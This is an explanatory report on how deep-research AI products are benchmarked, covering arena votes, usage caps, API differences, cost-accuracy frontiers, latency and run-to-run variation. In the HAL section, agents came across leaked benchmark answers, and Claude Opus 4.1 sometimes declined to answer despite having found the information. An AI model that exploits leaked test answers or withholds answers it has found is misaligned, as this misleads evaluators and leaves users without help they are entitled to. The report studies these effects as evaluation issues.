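| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1130 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 1125 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks, the rank correlation for *n* systems is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

In the paper, only Claude and Perplexity swap places, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210, or 0.943. A random order would have only a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing this well, so the agreement is probably real. But with only six systems, small changes in the ranking shift ρ a lot. On the later leaderboard, o3 moves from third to first, and the correlation with the same Search Arena ranks drops to 0.83.

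The voters' ranking is also uncertain. Gemini, o3 and Grok are within four points of each other, a gap that would take tens of thousands of direct votes to confirm. Arena counts systems as tied when their plausible ranges of rank overlap, and in LMArena's *Search Arena* (2025), a snapshot from a month earlier, second to fifth place were tied. If voters had ranked Gemini, o3 and Grok in the opposite order, DR-Arena's correlation would have been 0.71, even with its own ranking unchanged.

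Gao and colleagues also compare DR-Arena with earlier benchmarks, including DeepResearch Bench, which has a correlation of 0.40 with Search Arena, based on four systems. A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because a benchmark of long reports could reasonably rank systems differently from people voting on short answers.

Some of the agreement may come from the examiner's instructions, which are to simulate human preference, favour answers with more citations, and reward bold headings, bullet points and tables. In the paper's example match, Perplexity's model won the first round because it used bullet points, although Claude had given the same facts in paragraphs. An examiner with these instructions will predict votes better, but it will also copy the voters' bias towards answers with more citations.

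In the later leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 won 66% of its matches against GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 won 60% against o3, and o3 won 66% against Claude Opus 4.6. No set of ratings can reproduce this cycle. If each pair played about 30 matches, as in the paper, each win rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the cycle could be due to chance.

More importantly for the planner, all six systems in the paper were models with search turned on, not products that write long reports. The correlation is decent evidence that an automated examiner can roughly reproduce votes on search answers, but it doesn't show that the examiner could choose between two 20-page reports on buses.

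### LitReview Arena: keeping the votes

For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare long drafts of literature reviews on subjects they knew. For each pair, the voter chose a winner on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness, or answered "tie" or "both bad". People wrote some of the drafts, so the ratings also show how systems compare with human writers.

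The AI systems won 208 of the 904 decisive matches against human drafts, or 23%. GPT-5.2 rated highest among them for overall usefulness, at 1449, compared with 1669 for the human drafts. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research had 1286 and OpenAI's deep research had 874, below Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested as a plain language model.

These ratings may exaggerate the gaps. With a 220-point deficit on the usual scale, GPT-5.2 should win 22% of its matches against human drafts, and the weaker systems far fewer. Yet all the systems together won 23%. Either GPT-5.2 played most of those matches, or the weaker systems are closer to people than their ratings indicate.

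The voters agreed 86% of the time on which draft was more useful overall, but only 56% on which better supported its claims. GPT-5.2 had its best result on support, where it came within 29 points of the human drafts, but this is weak evidence because even matched experts disagreed so often.

Zhao and colleagues then released about 3,000 of the judgments as a fixed dataset, so anyone can test an automated judge against the same expert votes without recruiting experts again. When the researchers tested Qwen3-235B this way, it ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten for overall usefulness. They report a rank correlation of 0.47 with the experts and conclude that such judges are badly misaligned.

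The published ratings suggest that Qwen's ranking differed from the experts' almost entirely in where it placed the human drafts. Without those drafts, the two rankings of the other nine systems have a correlation of 0.97. On individual pairs, however, Qwen agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. RACE also agreed with experts more closely on averages than on individual pairs.

The researchers improved the judge by showing it earlier expert votes on similar drafts, along with research suggestions from human drafts. This version, LitJudge, reached a correlation of 0.79. Since the original judge's main mistake was to undervalue human drafts, much of the gain may come from teaching it to prefer them, which would be of little use to someone comparing two products.

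A frozen dataset also can't rank a system that nobody has voted on. Ranking a new model requires either more expert votes or an automated judge such as LitJudge, and using a judge brings back the uncertainty that the votes were meant to remove. The topics will also age, since they come from surveys published between 2022 and 2025, and nearly all the votes concern AI research. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge trained on such votes could favour familiar styles and fashionable subjects. New voters with different tastes can correct this over time in a live arena, but a frozen dataset keeps the preferences of the same 105 people.

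## How testers get reports from products with usage caps or no API

An arena needs two reports for every vote, and a benchmark needs one report per task from each system. A tester can run an open-source agent as often as the budget allows, but commercial products are much harder to test at that scale. Claude's Research feature has no API, and ChatGPT's deep research no longer has one, so someone has to enter each request in the app and save the result. The apps also have usage caps, which limit how much research an account can request in a given period.

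### APIs and caps in late 2026

| Product | API version | Usage cap in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research in ChatGPT | None since July 23, 2026 | Varies by plan; numbers not public |
| Deep Research in the Gemini app | Two preview agents, Deep Research and Deep Research Max | An allowance shared with other features, up to a weekly limit |
| Research in Claude | None | Numbers not public |

ChatGPT shows subscribers how many research tasks they have left. On plans with a fixed monthly allowance, the count resets every 30 days from the first use, according to OpenAI. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes exact limits. A tester may therefore have to subscribe to find out how many reports a plan allows.

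Google used to publish exact report limits. In September 2025, its most expensive plan allowed 200 reports a day, according to BetaNews' *Google explains Gemini Apps limits and upgrades for Google AI subscribers*. By May 2026, Google listed 120 for that plan. Its help pages now describe an allowance that refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. How long the allowance lasts depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the chat, and Google warns that Deep Research uses it up faster. Testers therefore can't calculate in advance how many reports they will get, and a benchmark with hard tasks may take longer to collect than one with easy tasks. Work and school accounts still had fixed caps in August 2026, from 5 reports a month to 120 a day, according to Google.

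The plan can also determine which model writes the report. In September 2025, free Gemini users got reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paying users got them from the stronger 2.5 Pro. In April 2025, ChatGPT automatically switched paying users to a lightweight version once they had used up their standard reports, according to The Decoder. The lightweight version scored 45.6% on BrowseComp, against 51.5% for the standard one. A tester who continued past the cap would have collected reports from both versions under one product name.

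### How the API version differs from the product

When OpenAI added deep research to its API in June 2025, it offered developers the same models as in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*. But OpenAI explains in its guide for developers that in ChatGPT, a smaller model first asked the user clarifying questions and then rewrote the request as a detailed prompt. The API skipped both steps, so its research model started on whatever text it received.

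This would matter a lot for the transport planner's request, which omits the size of the bus fleet. In ChatGPT, the planner could have supplied the number when asked, and the rewritten prompt would have included it. OpenAI's sample instructions for rewriting also call for tables where useful and specify which kinds of sources to prefer. The same short request would probably have produced a vaguer report through the API, even with the same model. Developers could add the two steps themselves, but they couldn't confirm that their version matched ChatGPT's.

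ChatGPT and the API also came to use different models for deep research. By February 2026, ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5.2, while the API still offered the o3 and o4-mini versions from June 2025. *DRACO* tested these older versions in February 2026, so its OpenAI scores are probably for versions that ChatGPT users no longer got by default.

OpenAI then shut down both API versions on July 23, 2026, three months after announcing the shutdown, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. For long research tasks, OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra with web search and a high reasoning setting. Astra is a general model, and nothing in OpenAI's documentation suggests that this setup reproduces ChatGPT's research feature.

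The new route is better for testing in some ways. It can return every address the model consulted, including those the report doesn't cite, and testers can block up to 100 websites that might contain a benchmark's answers. They can also remove the usual limit on how much text the searches return, as OpenAI suggests for evaluations that involve many pages. But these fuller records describe a different system from the one in ChatGPT.

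Google's app and API versions seem more alike, since Haas and Tadepalli write that the API uses the same research infrastructure as the app. The API version also has a date in its name, which a tester can report with a score. The first was "deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025", according to VentureBeat, and Google now lists "deep-research-preview-04-2026". App users choose between "Thinking" and "Pro", labels that can stay the same when the underlying model changes.

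Perplexity and the start-up Parallel also sell deep research through APIs, according to Vani Agarwal, a student who runs the Deep Research API Index. The index is a small arena where visitors compare API systems in blind votes. It can include Google's agent, but its results don't necessarily apply to the Gemini app.

### Collecting reports by hand

In 2025, Du and colleagues had to collect much of the data for DeepResearch Bench by hand because many systems had no public API. On the project's page, they thank ten people by name for this work. Other teams also used the products' own interfaces, including the TaxoBench researchers, who test how well agents find and organise scientific papers. The team behind Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, captured reports from product websites between December 2 and 15, 2025.

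Du and colleagues recorded their collection dates because the companies were not open about when they updated their products:

| Product | Collection dates in 2025 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | April 27–29 | 3 days |
| Grok Deeper Search | April 27–29 | 3 days |
| Perplexity Deep Research | April 1–29 | 29 days |
| OpenAI deep research | April 1 – May 8 | 38 days |

The longer a collection takes, the more likely the product is to change partway through. OpenAI introduced its lightweight version during these 38 days, so some of the benchmark's reports could have come from that version, though the dates alone aren't enough to tell. Du and colleagues also say they couldn't confirm whether Google had updated its product while they were collecting the reference reports.

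The date a report was collected helps later readers most when the company has announced its changes. If an update was never announced, readers can't tell from the date whether a report came before or after it. Testers can reduce the effect of updates on their comparison by submitting each task to every product on the same day, instead of finishing one product before starting the next. An update halfway through would then affect half the tasks, and the testers could compare results from the two halves.

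Saving the reports is at least as important. DeepResearch Bench publishes the full text of the reports it grades, so when Google withdrew the model used as the benchmark's judge, the maintainers could plan to regrade the original systems without running them again. They couldn't have recreated those reports, because the products of spring 2025 no longer exist in the same form. The maintainers ask developers of closed systems to submit their reports with a link to the product or its API, but a product link leads only to the current version.

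### What an arena of six products would need

An arena comparing six systems has 15 pairs to test. An 80% chance of detecting a 48-point rating gap requires 400 votes per pair, or 6,000 votes in total. If every vote uses a new pair of reports, the arena needs 12,000 reports, 2,000 from each system.

The table shows how long one account would take to collect 2,000 reports under the most recent caps with published numbers. Google's caps are from May 2026, before the shared allowance. ChatGPT's are from April 2025 and cover only the standard version.

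| Plan | Cap | Time for 2,000 reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, free | 5 a month | 33 years | Google |
| Google AI Plus | 12 a day | 167 days | Google |
| Google AI Pro | 20 a day | 100 days | Google |
| Google AI Ultra | 120 a day | 17 days | Google |
| ChatGPT Plus | 10 a month | 17 years | The Decoder |
| ChatGPT Pro | 125 a month | 16 months | The Decoder |

Sixteen ChatGPT Pro accounts could have produced the 2,000 reports in a month, if OpenAI had allowed it. Even without a cap, a single account would have needed 28 days to run them one after another at 20 minutes each. Google also limits how many research requests a Gemini user can run at the same time.

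When a product has an API, the main obstacle is cost. At Google's estimated prices, 2,000 reports would cost $2,000 to $6,000 with Deep Research and $6,000 to $14,000 with Max. A well-funded arena could afford that, but it would be testing the API versions.

### Reusing stored reports

Collecting the reports once and showing them to many voters costs less. With 100 shared prompts, the six systems write 600 reports. Each prompt gives 15 pairs of reports, so voters have 1,500 pairs to compare. One Google AI Pro account could have collected Gemini's 100 reports in five days under the May caps, and one ChatGPT Pro account could have collected ChatGPT's 100 within a month's allowance in 2025.

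But 6,000 votes on 1,500 pairings means four votes on each, and those four aren't independent. If ChatGPT happened to write an unusually poor report on hydrogen buses, all four voters would see it. Let ρ be the correlation between two votes on the same pairing. The 400 votes for each pair of systems are then worth about

400 / (1 + 3ρ)

independent votes. When two systems are evenly matched overall and two voters agree on a share *a* of pairings, ρ = 2*a* − 1. Experts agreed with Search Arena's users 68% of the time, which gives a ρ of 0.36 and reduces 400 votes to about 190. SciArena's experts agreed with each other 82% of the time, which gives a ρ of 0.64 and reduces the total to about 140.

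Recruiting more voters doesn't solve this. However many people vote, the total for each pair of systems can't exceed 100/ρ independent votes, which is about 280 in the first case and 160 in the second. More prompts help much more:

| Design | Reports per system | Reports in total | Distinct pairings | Votes per pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reports for every vote | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 1 |
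| 400 stored prompts | 400 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 1 |
| 100 stored prompts | 100 | 600 | 1,500 | 4 |

With 400 prompts, no two votes on the same pair of systems share a report, and the arena needs only a fifth as many reports as the first design. Each report still appears in five pairings, so one bad report can hurt a system against all its competitors. Even so, this design seems the best compromise if the testers can write 400 good prompts and the caps allow 400 reports per system.

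Storing reports doesn't reduce how much voters have to read. Du and colleagues estimate that even an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to review one report properly. At that rate, 6,000 votes, each comparing two reports, would take 6,000 to 12,000 hours.

Voters also can't ask their own questions. The planner might be a good judge of bus reports but would be voting on someone else's request, perhaps about a city with milder winters. Testers can partly make up for this by collecting prompts from people who need the answers and having them vote once the reports are ready, but each person could cast only a few votes this way.

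Reports also go out of date. A voter in March may mark down a December report for missing a price change in January. This hurts every system about equally if all the reports date from the same week. But if the testers add a new product in March without rerunning the others, the new product can draw on three more months of news. The arena's rankings will also still cover the December versions after the companies have replaced them.

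### Other ways the comparison can go wrong

In a live arena, voters have to wait for the reports, and many will leave. Two fast systems might finish in ten minutes, but a pair that includes a slow one might take half an hour. The slow system would then collect fewer votes, mostly from people patient enough to wait. These voters may value thoroughness more than those who left, which would favor the slow system. Sending voters a link when both reports are ready would help, but some still wouldn't come back. Using stored reports avoids the wait.

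A report's appearance can also reveal which product wrote it. ChatGPT displays its reports with a table of contents and a list of sources, and Gemini's agent can add charts. A voter who recognises the layout may vote for the brand. Testers can export the reports as plain text and put all the citations in one style, keeping the links so that voters can still open them. But if a chart made the bus costs easy to compare, removing it takes away something the customer would have paid for.

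An account's history and settings may also affect its reports. ChatGPT's deep research can use connected apps automatically where permissions allow, so one tester's account might draw on company documents that another tester doesn't have. Using fresh accounts with memory turned off and no connected apps makes the test fairer. But the results may understate how useful the products are to people who have connected their files, as the planner might have done with the city's maintenance records.

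Some products ask questions before the run, and testers must choose how to answer. FutureSearch's standard reply is "You decide", which treats every task alike but doesn't reward good questions. A better method would be to write a short fact sheet for each task in advance, with details such as "60 buses" and "costs over 12 years", and reveal those details only when a product asks for them. Products that ask useful questions would then benefit, as they do in ordinary use.

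Terms of service limit what testers can do with a subscription. On its ChatGPT Pro help page, OpenAI prohibits reselling access and using ChatGPT to power third-party services. An arena that forwards its visitors' requests to a ChatGPT account might well count as such a service. OpenAI can also temporarily restrict an account it suspects of misuse, which could interrupt the collection of reports. Saving 100 reports by hand for a study looks less like a third-party service, but testers should check the current terms before using a script to operate the app.

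These obstacles affect closed products more than open ones. A researcher with a small budget can run an open-source agent overnight but may need weeks to collect the same number of reports from ChatGPT. Open systems and products with APIs therefore tend to appear in more tests. A product may be missing from a leaderboard because it was too difficult to test.

### What each remedy can compare

The most direct remedy is for companies to give testers special access without a cap. An arena could then use voters' own questions and collect enough fresh reports for all 15 pairs. This would allow a fair comparison of the versions the companies supplied. However, a company that knows it is being tested could supply a version that searches longer than the one its customers get. To check for this, testers could buy ordinary subscriptions without identifying themselves, collect a few dozen reports and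 have voters compare them blindly with those obtained through special access.

Recording the version and date takes almost no effort and should be standard. It keeps a comparison valid as a record of how the products performed at the time. For example, results from December 2–15, 2025, can show which product was better in those two weeks, but the planner can't rely on them to decide which one to buy a year later. A version name in an API is more useful than a date because testers can run that version again until the company retires it. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice for specialised models such as its former research versions, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

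Collecting reports more than once can reveal unannounced updates. Testers might run the same 20 prompts at the start and end of a collection and ask voters which report in each pair is better. If the product hasn't changed, the later report should win about ten times. It would need to win or lose at least 15 times to suggest a real difference, because chance produces a result that lopsided only about 4% of the time. Twenty prompts can therefore detect a major change but would usually miss a small one. New information on the web could also improve the later reports without an update. Running several products on the same prompts helps separate the two explanations, because new information would tend to improve all the products' reports, while an update would tend to improve only one product's.

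Finally, testers can skip the products and run each company's model in a common scaffold with the same search tool, as FutureSearch does on its leaderboard. This avoids the apps' usage caps and lets testers give every model the same saved pages. Comparisons between models stay valid, at least for that scaffold, and this is probably the best choice for a developer deciding which model to build on. But it leaves out the products' clarifying questions, research plans and search tools. It also misses gains like the one Perplexity's product showed on *DRACO* over the Claude model it runs on, which would matter to a planner choosing a subscription.

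## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: measuring cost, time and variation between runs

Testing models outside the companies' apps avoids usage caps and lets testers record what each answer costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University, tested nine models this way on nine benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs, each one agent's attempt at one task, at a total cost of about $40,000, or a little under $2 per run.

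All the runs used the same test harness, the software that gives agents their tasks and collects the answers. To connect an agent, a developer supplies a function that takes a task and returns an answer. The harness runs each task in isolation, logs every call to a model, calculates the cost from the number of tokens, and marks the answer. Using hundreds of virtual machines at once cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

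By October 2026 the data covered 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). The results below come from the original paper, whose models date from 2025.

### Which tasks resemble web research

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Resemblance to web research |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer hard questions by searching and reasoning | Close |
| AssistantBench | Find facts for everyday tasks on several websites | Close |
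| Online Mind2Web | Operate websites, for example by setting a shop's filters | Partial |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code | Slight |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyse and plot scientific data | Slight |
| SciCode | Program scientific algorithms | None |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix reported faults in software | None |
| USACO | Solve programming-contest problems | None |
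| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests | None |

Even the GAIA and AssistantBench tasks have short answers, and no HAL task requires a cited report. But one of the two scaffolds that HAL used for GAIA was Open Deep Research, an open-source research agent from Hugging Face. HAL's GAIA results are therefore its best evidence about the cost of web research.

### Reasoning effort and leaked answers

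Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Kapoor and colleagues compared a higher setting with a lower one in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. They report in the abstract that more reasoning reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 cases they count include those in which accuracy stayed the same. A fair coin tossed 36 times would land heads at least 21 times in about one trial in five. So the extra reasoning didn't reliably help these models, but there is little evidence that it generally hurt them.

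The effect of reasoning effort could also depend on the scaffold. On GAIA, raising o4-mini's effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 47.9% to 55.8% in Open Deep Research, but lowered it from 58.2% to 54.5% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. With 165 questions and mostly single runs, either change could be due to chance.

Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search the logs for suspicious behaviour. On AssistantBench it found eight cases of contamination, in which an agent came across the answer in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. The abstract describes agents as searching for the benchmark instead of solving the task, but in the published examples the agents seem to have found these pages by accident while searching for the subject of the question. One agent ignored the leaked answer and kept looking, and another planned to confirm it elsewhere.

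The logs showed a more expensive mistake in the airline test, where the benchmark's official agent came with worked examples that included questions from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard their runs with this agent, which had cost about $1,000.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

If one system is both more accurate and cheaper than another, a buyer who cares only about those two things has no reason to choose the other. On a plot with cost along the bottom and accuracy up the side, the better system lies above and to the left. The systems that no other system beats in this way form the Pareto frontier. This selection from HAL's GAIA results uses prices from September 2025:

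| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Cost of 165 questions | Beaten on both by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, high reasoning | General-purpose | 64.8% | $666 | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | General-purpose | 64.2% | $122 | None |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | Open Deep Research | 62.8% | $360 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | General-purpose | 58.2% | $73 | None |
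| Claude Opus 4 | Open Deep Research | 57.6% | $1,686 | o4-mini and others |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | General-purpose | 54.5% | $59 | None |
| DeepSeek V3 | General-purpose | 36.4% | $29 | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General-purpose | 32.7% | $8 | None |

Claude Opus 4 in Open Deep Research cost 23 times as much as o4-mini with low reasoning and got slightly fewer questions right. In the general-purpose scaffold, Opus 4 is on the frontier, but only because it answered one more question correctly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for an extra $543. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also on the frontier, although it got two-thirds of the questions wrong.

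HAL applies a stricter rule, which also excludes DeepSeek V3. It keeps a system only if no random mixture of other systems is more accurate at the same cost. For example, a tester could send 42% of the questions, chosen at random, to o4-mini with high reasoning and the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash. This mixture would cost about $29, the same as DeepSeek V3, but its expected accuracy would be higher, at about 42%.

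The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks. On AssistantBench, Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning scored 13.8% for $780, while o3 scored 38.8% for $15. The instruction not to guess may explain part of that gap, because Kapoor and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the right information.

The cost figures may also be wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that a cost column on HAL counted some model calls twice, more for some systems than for others. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error. It could nearly double a listed cost, which might change the order of two systems with similar costs but can't explain a 23-fold difference.

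### From cost per run to cost per acceptable report

A research system's running costs include model tokens, search fees and charges for fetching pages. If these add up to *c* for an average attempt, and a share *f* of attempts produce a finished report, then

cost per report = *c* / *f*

This assumes that a failed run costs as much as a successful one. A run that crashes at the start costs less, while one that gets stuck in a loop may cost more.

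Tokens are often the largest part of the cost, and most of them come from reading. *DRACO* reports that Perplexity's system with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 778,711 input tokens and 8,807 output tokens per task. At the September 2025 prices that HAL lists, that many tokens would cost $1.06 with GPT-5 and $12.34 with Claude Opus 4.1. Caching, in which a provider charges less for text that the model has already processed, can lower the cost substantially, so a published cost should come with a note on whether it includes this discount.

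The user may also reject some of the finished reports. If checking a report costs *h* and the user accepts a share *a* of them, then

cost per acceptable report = (*c*/*f* + *h*) / *a*

Here is an invented example for the transport planner, whose time costs $60 an hour and who needs half an hour to check each report:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, searches and page fetching per attempt | $2.00 | $6.00 |
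| Attempts that produce a report | 80% | 96% |
| Cost per report | $2.50 | $6.25 |
| Reports that the planner accepts | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per acceptable report, without checking | $5.00 | $7.81 |
| Cost per acceptable report, with checking | $65.00 | $45.31 |

System A is cheaper if the planner's time is left out. With that time included, it costs about $20 more, because the planner has to check two reports to get one good one. System B is cheaper overall once a check takes more than about four minutes. The formula also assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If a question about hydrogen buses is too hard for System A, running it again adds to the cost without producing an acceptable report.

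### Comparing a subscription with an API

An API charges for each report, but a subscription costs the same each month whether the user orders one report or fifty. The two prices can be compared only by assuming a number of reports. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and the API costs $2 per report, the middle of Google's estimate for its standard agent:

| Reports per month | Subscription, per report | API, per report |
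|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| 10 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 40 | $0.50 | $2.00 |

The subscription is cheaper above ten reports a month, if its usage cap allows that many. But it also includes ordinary chat and other features. If the planner would pay $12 a month for those alone, research accounts for only $8 of the price, and the break-even point falls to four reports. For someone who already subscribes, another report within the cap costs nothing extra.

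### How quickly prices fall

These figures go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that token prices for a given level of benchmark performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level.

The rate also varies between tasks. *The Price of Progress* cites other estimates that the cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting one correct answer, fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

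If the cost of running GAIA fell 10-fold a year, which is the slow end of Epoch AI's range, matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet's $122 result from September 2025 would cost about $7 in December 2026. But the price of a report may not fall as fast, because newer systems may read more pages to produce a better report. A reported cost therefore means little without a date, and comparisons should use prices from the same week.

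### How long a report takes

Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the finished report. Average latency can be misleading for long tasks. If nine runs take 8 minutes and one takes an hour, the average is 13.2 minutes, although the median is 8. The planner would want to know both the median and how long the slowest tenth of runs take, especially with a council meeting that afternoon.

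Timeouts can distort both the times and the scores. If a tester stops every run after 45 minutes and leaves out the unfinished ones, the system looks faster than it is. Counting them as wrong answers instead makes the system look less accurate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes a test with a limit of 120 seconds per question that marked unfinished runs as incorrect. One of the models was OpenAI's o4-mini deep research, which averaged almost 24 minutes on *DRACO*'s harder tasks. If the limit applied to that model too, some of its wrong answers may have been unfinished runs. Testers should report the share of runs that time out separately.

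Server load also affects latency. HAL collected timing data, but Kapoor and colleagues don't consider it reliable, because running hundreds of tasks at once causes delays that an ordinary user wouldn't face. Running the tasks one after another would have taken weeks. Testers of commercial products can spread their requests over different hours and days.

When a system asks clarifying questions, testers should record its working time separately from the time the user takes to answer, since the user cares about both. If a product asks about the size of the bus fleet and the planner replies after lunch, the report may arrive two hours after the request, although the system worked for only 20 minutes.

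*DRACO* reports these averages from early 2026:

| System | Average time | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 3.0 minutes | 669,389 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 3.2 minutes | 691,338 |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.1 minutes | 778,711 |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.5) | 7.7 minutes | 768,555 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9.9 minutes | 315,548 |
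| OpenAI deep research (o4-mini) | 23.7 minutes | 40,891 |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 30.1 minutes | 44,587 |

The fastest deep-research product also had the highest quality score, so a longer wait didn't mean a better report. Surprisingly, the slowest system had one of the lowest token counts. OpenAI's count may have omitted some of the text its system read. If so, the last column doesn't measure the same thing for every company.

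OpenAI has since withdrawn both of its API versions, and Google has replaced the Gemini agent, so most of these times do not describe current products. The companies give only rough ranges for those. Neither these ranges nor *DRACO*'s averages show how long the slowest tenth of runs take.

### How much repeated runs differ

The same request can also produce a different report each time. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, ran an open-source agent ten times on each of 20 questions and compared the answers, the findings and the citations. If two reports have *m* and *n* citations and share *k* of them, the variation between them is

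1 − *k* / √(*mn*)

Two reports with ten citations each, four of them shared, have a variation of 0.6. The same formula applies to findings, and for answers it gives the probability that two runs disagree.

On questions from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark that requires complete lists, two runs of the basic agent differed 62% of the time. Variation was 0.83 for findings and 0.62 for citations.

To see where the differences arise, Zhai and colleagues made one part of the agent's work random at a time (writing search queries, condensing what it reads, or drawing conclusions from its notes) and kept the rest as predictable as possible. Randomness in the first step led to more varied reports than the same amount in the third, which makes sense because the first search affects all the later ones.

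The evidence is weaker for Zhai and colleagues' claim that drawing conclusions causes more variation than searching or condensing. When they added randomness to all of the first three steps, condensing caused about as much variation in the answers as drawing conclusions did.

Zhai and colleagues then made the agent write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format, and limited its early searches to those that several independent attempts had proposed. Average variation fell from 0.69 to 0.47, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. The drop in variation is 0.22, or about a third, although they call it a 22% reduction.

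A commercial product varied even more in its sources. For *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same cybersecurity request to Google's API ten times on one day in April 2026. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of items the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was 0.12 for named entities, such as organisations and products, and just over 0.01 for citations. A typical report cited 79 pages, so two reports would share only one or two.

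In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, citations varied less than findings. Their questions had definite answers and their agent cited only about six or seven pages, while an open-ended request about cybersecurity can draw on thousands of pages. Pykälä and Kaski tested only one request, but their result means that a citation check on one report covers only a small sample of the sources the system might use. It doesn't show that the ten reports disagreed, because different pages can support the same conclusion.

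Inconsistency matters most to someone who relies on every run. If an agent succeeds on a task 70% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of three independent runs will succeed, but only a 34% chance that all three will. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a substantial gap between these two rates for every model it tested. Token use also varied widely between runs, so a single run is a poor guide to cost as well.

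### How many repeats a comparison needs

Differences between individual reports partly cancel out in an average over many tasks. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, researchers ran two agents three times each. The standard deviation of the overall scores was only 1.2 points for one and 0.7 for the other. When they repeated only the automated judge's grading, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 0.95 points, so the judge can contribute about as much variation as the agent.

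Suppose two systems each do *R* runs on the same *T* tasks. Let *r* be the standard deviation of one system's score between runs of the same task, and *d* the standard deviation of the true difference between the systems from task to task. The standard error of the difference in their average scores is

√((*d*² + 2*r*²/*R*) / *T*)

For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the standard error should be no more than the gap divided by 2.8. If *r* and *d* are both 10 points, detecting a 3-point gap requires a standard error of about 1.07. Testers could achieve this in two ways:

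| Design | Reports per system | Cost at $2 per report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 14 runs each | 1,400 | $2,800 |
| 262 tasks, 1 run each | 262 | $524 |

Adding new tasks is better here than repeating the same ones, because repeats reduce only the variation between runs. They leave uncertain whether another 100 tasks would have favoured the other system. But if the tester cares only about these 100 tasks, perhaps because they are a firm's regular requests, *d* drops out of the formula and two runs of each task are enough.

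Smaller improvements take many more runs to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that testers would need about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement on a 500-task coding benchmark, and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

Few testers can afford repeated runs of expensive systems. HAL relied on single runs for most of its results because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* describes 64 runs per question for most models but only 8 for o4-mini deep research, because of the cost. HAL also hasn't tested every model with every scaffold, so a model may rank high partly because it ran in a better scaffold, and more runs can't correct for that.

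## Epoch AI's test on its own research tasks

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, tests whether AI models can produce work it could use. It gives them the kinds of jobs its staff do, and people grade the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November and found that none met that standard on any task.

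### From one researcher's job to 11 tasks

The test grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a February experiment in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three tasks to AI. The AI passed a task if Ho would use its work. One task was to write an article summarising how well people had forecast AI progress. Claude Opus 4.5 received the data and Epoch's earlier articles, then two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments. The resulting article was readable, but it had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

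Here the intended user grades the report. The transport planner, for example, may know that the city council has already ruled out a new depot, and would reject a report whose recommendation depends on one. An expert writing a checklist for strangers couldn't include that requirement.

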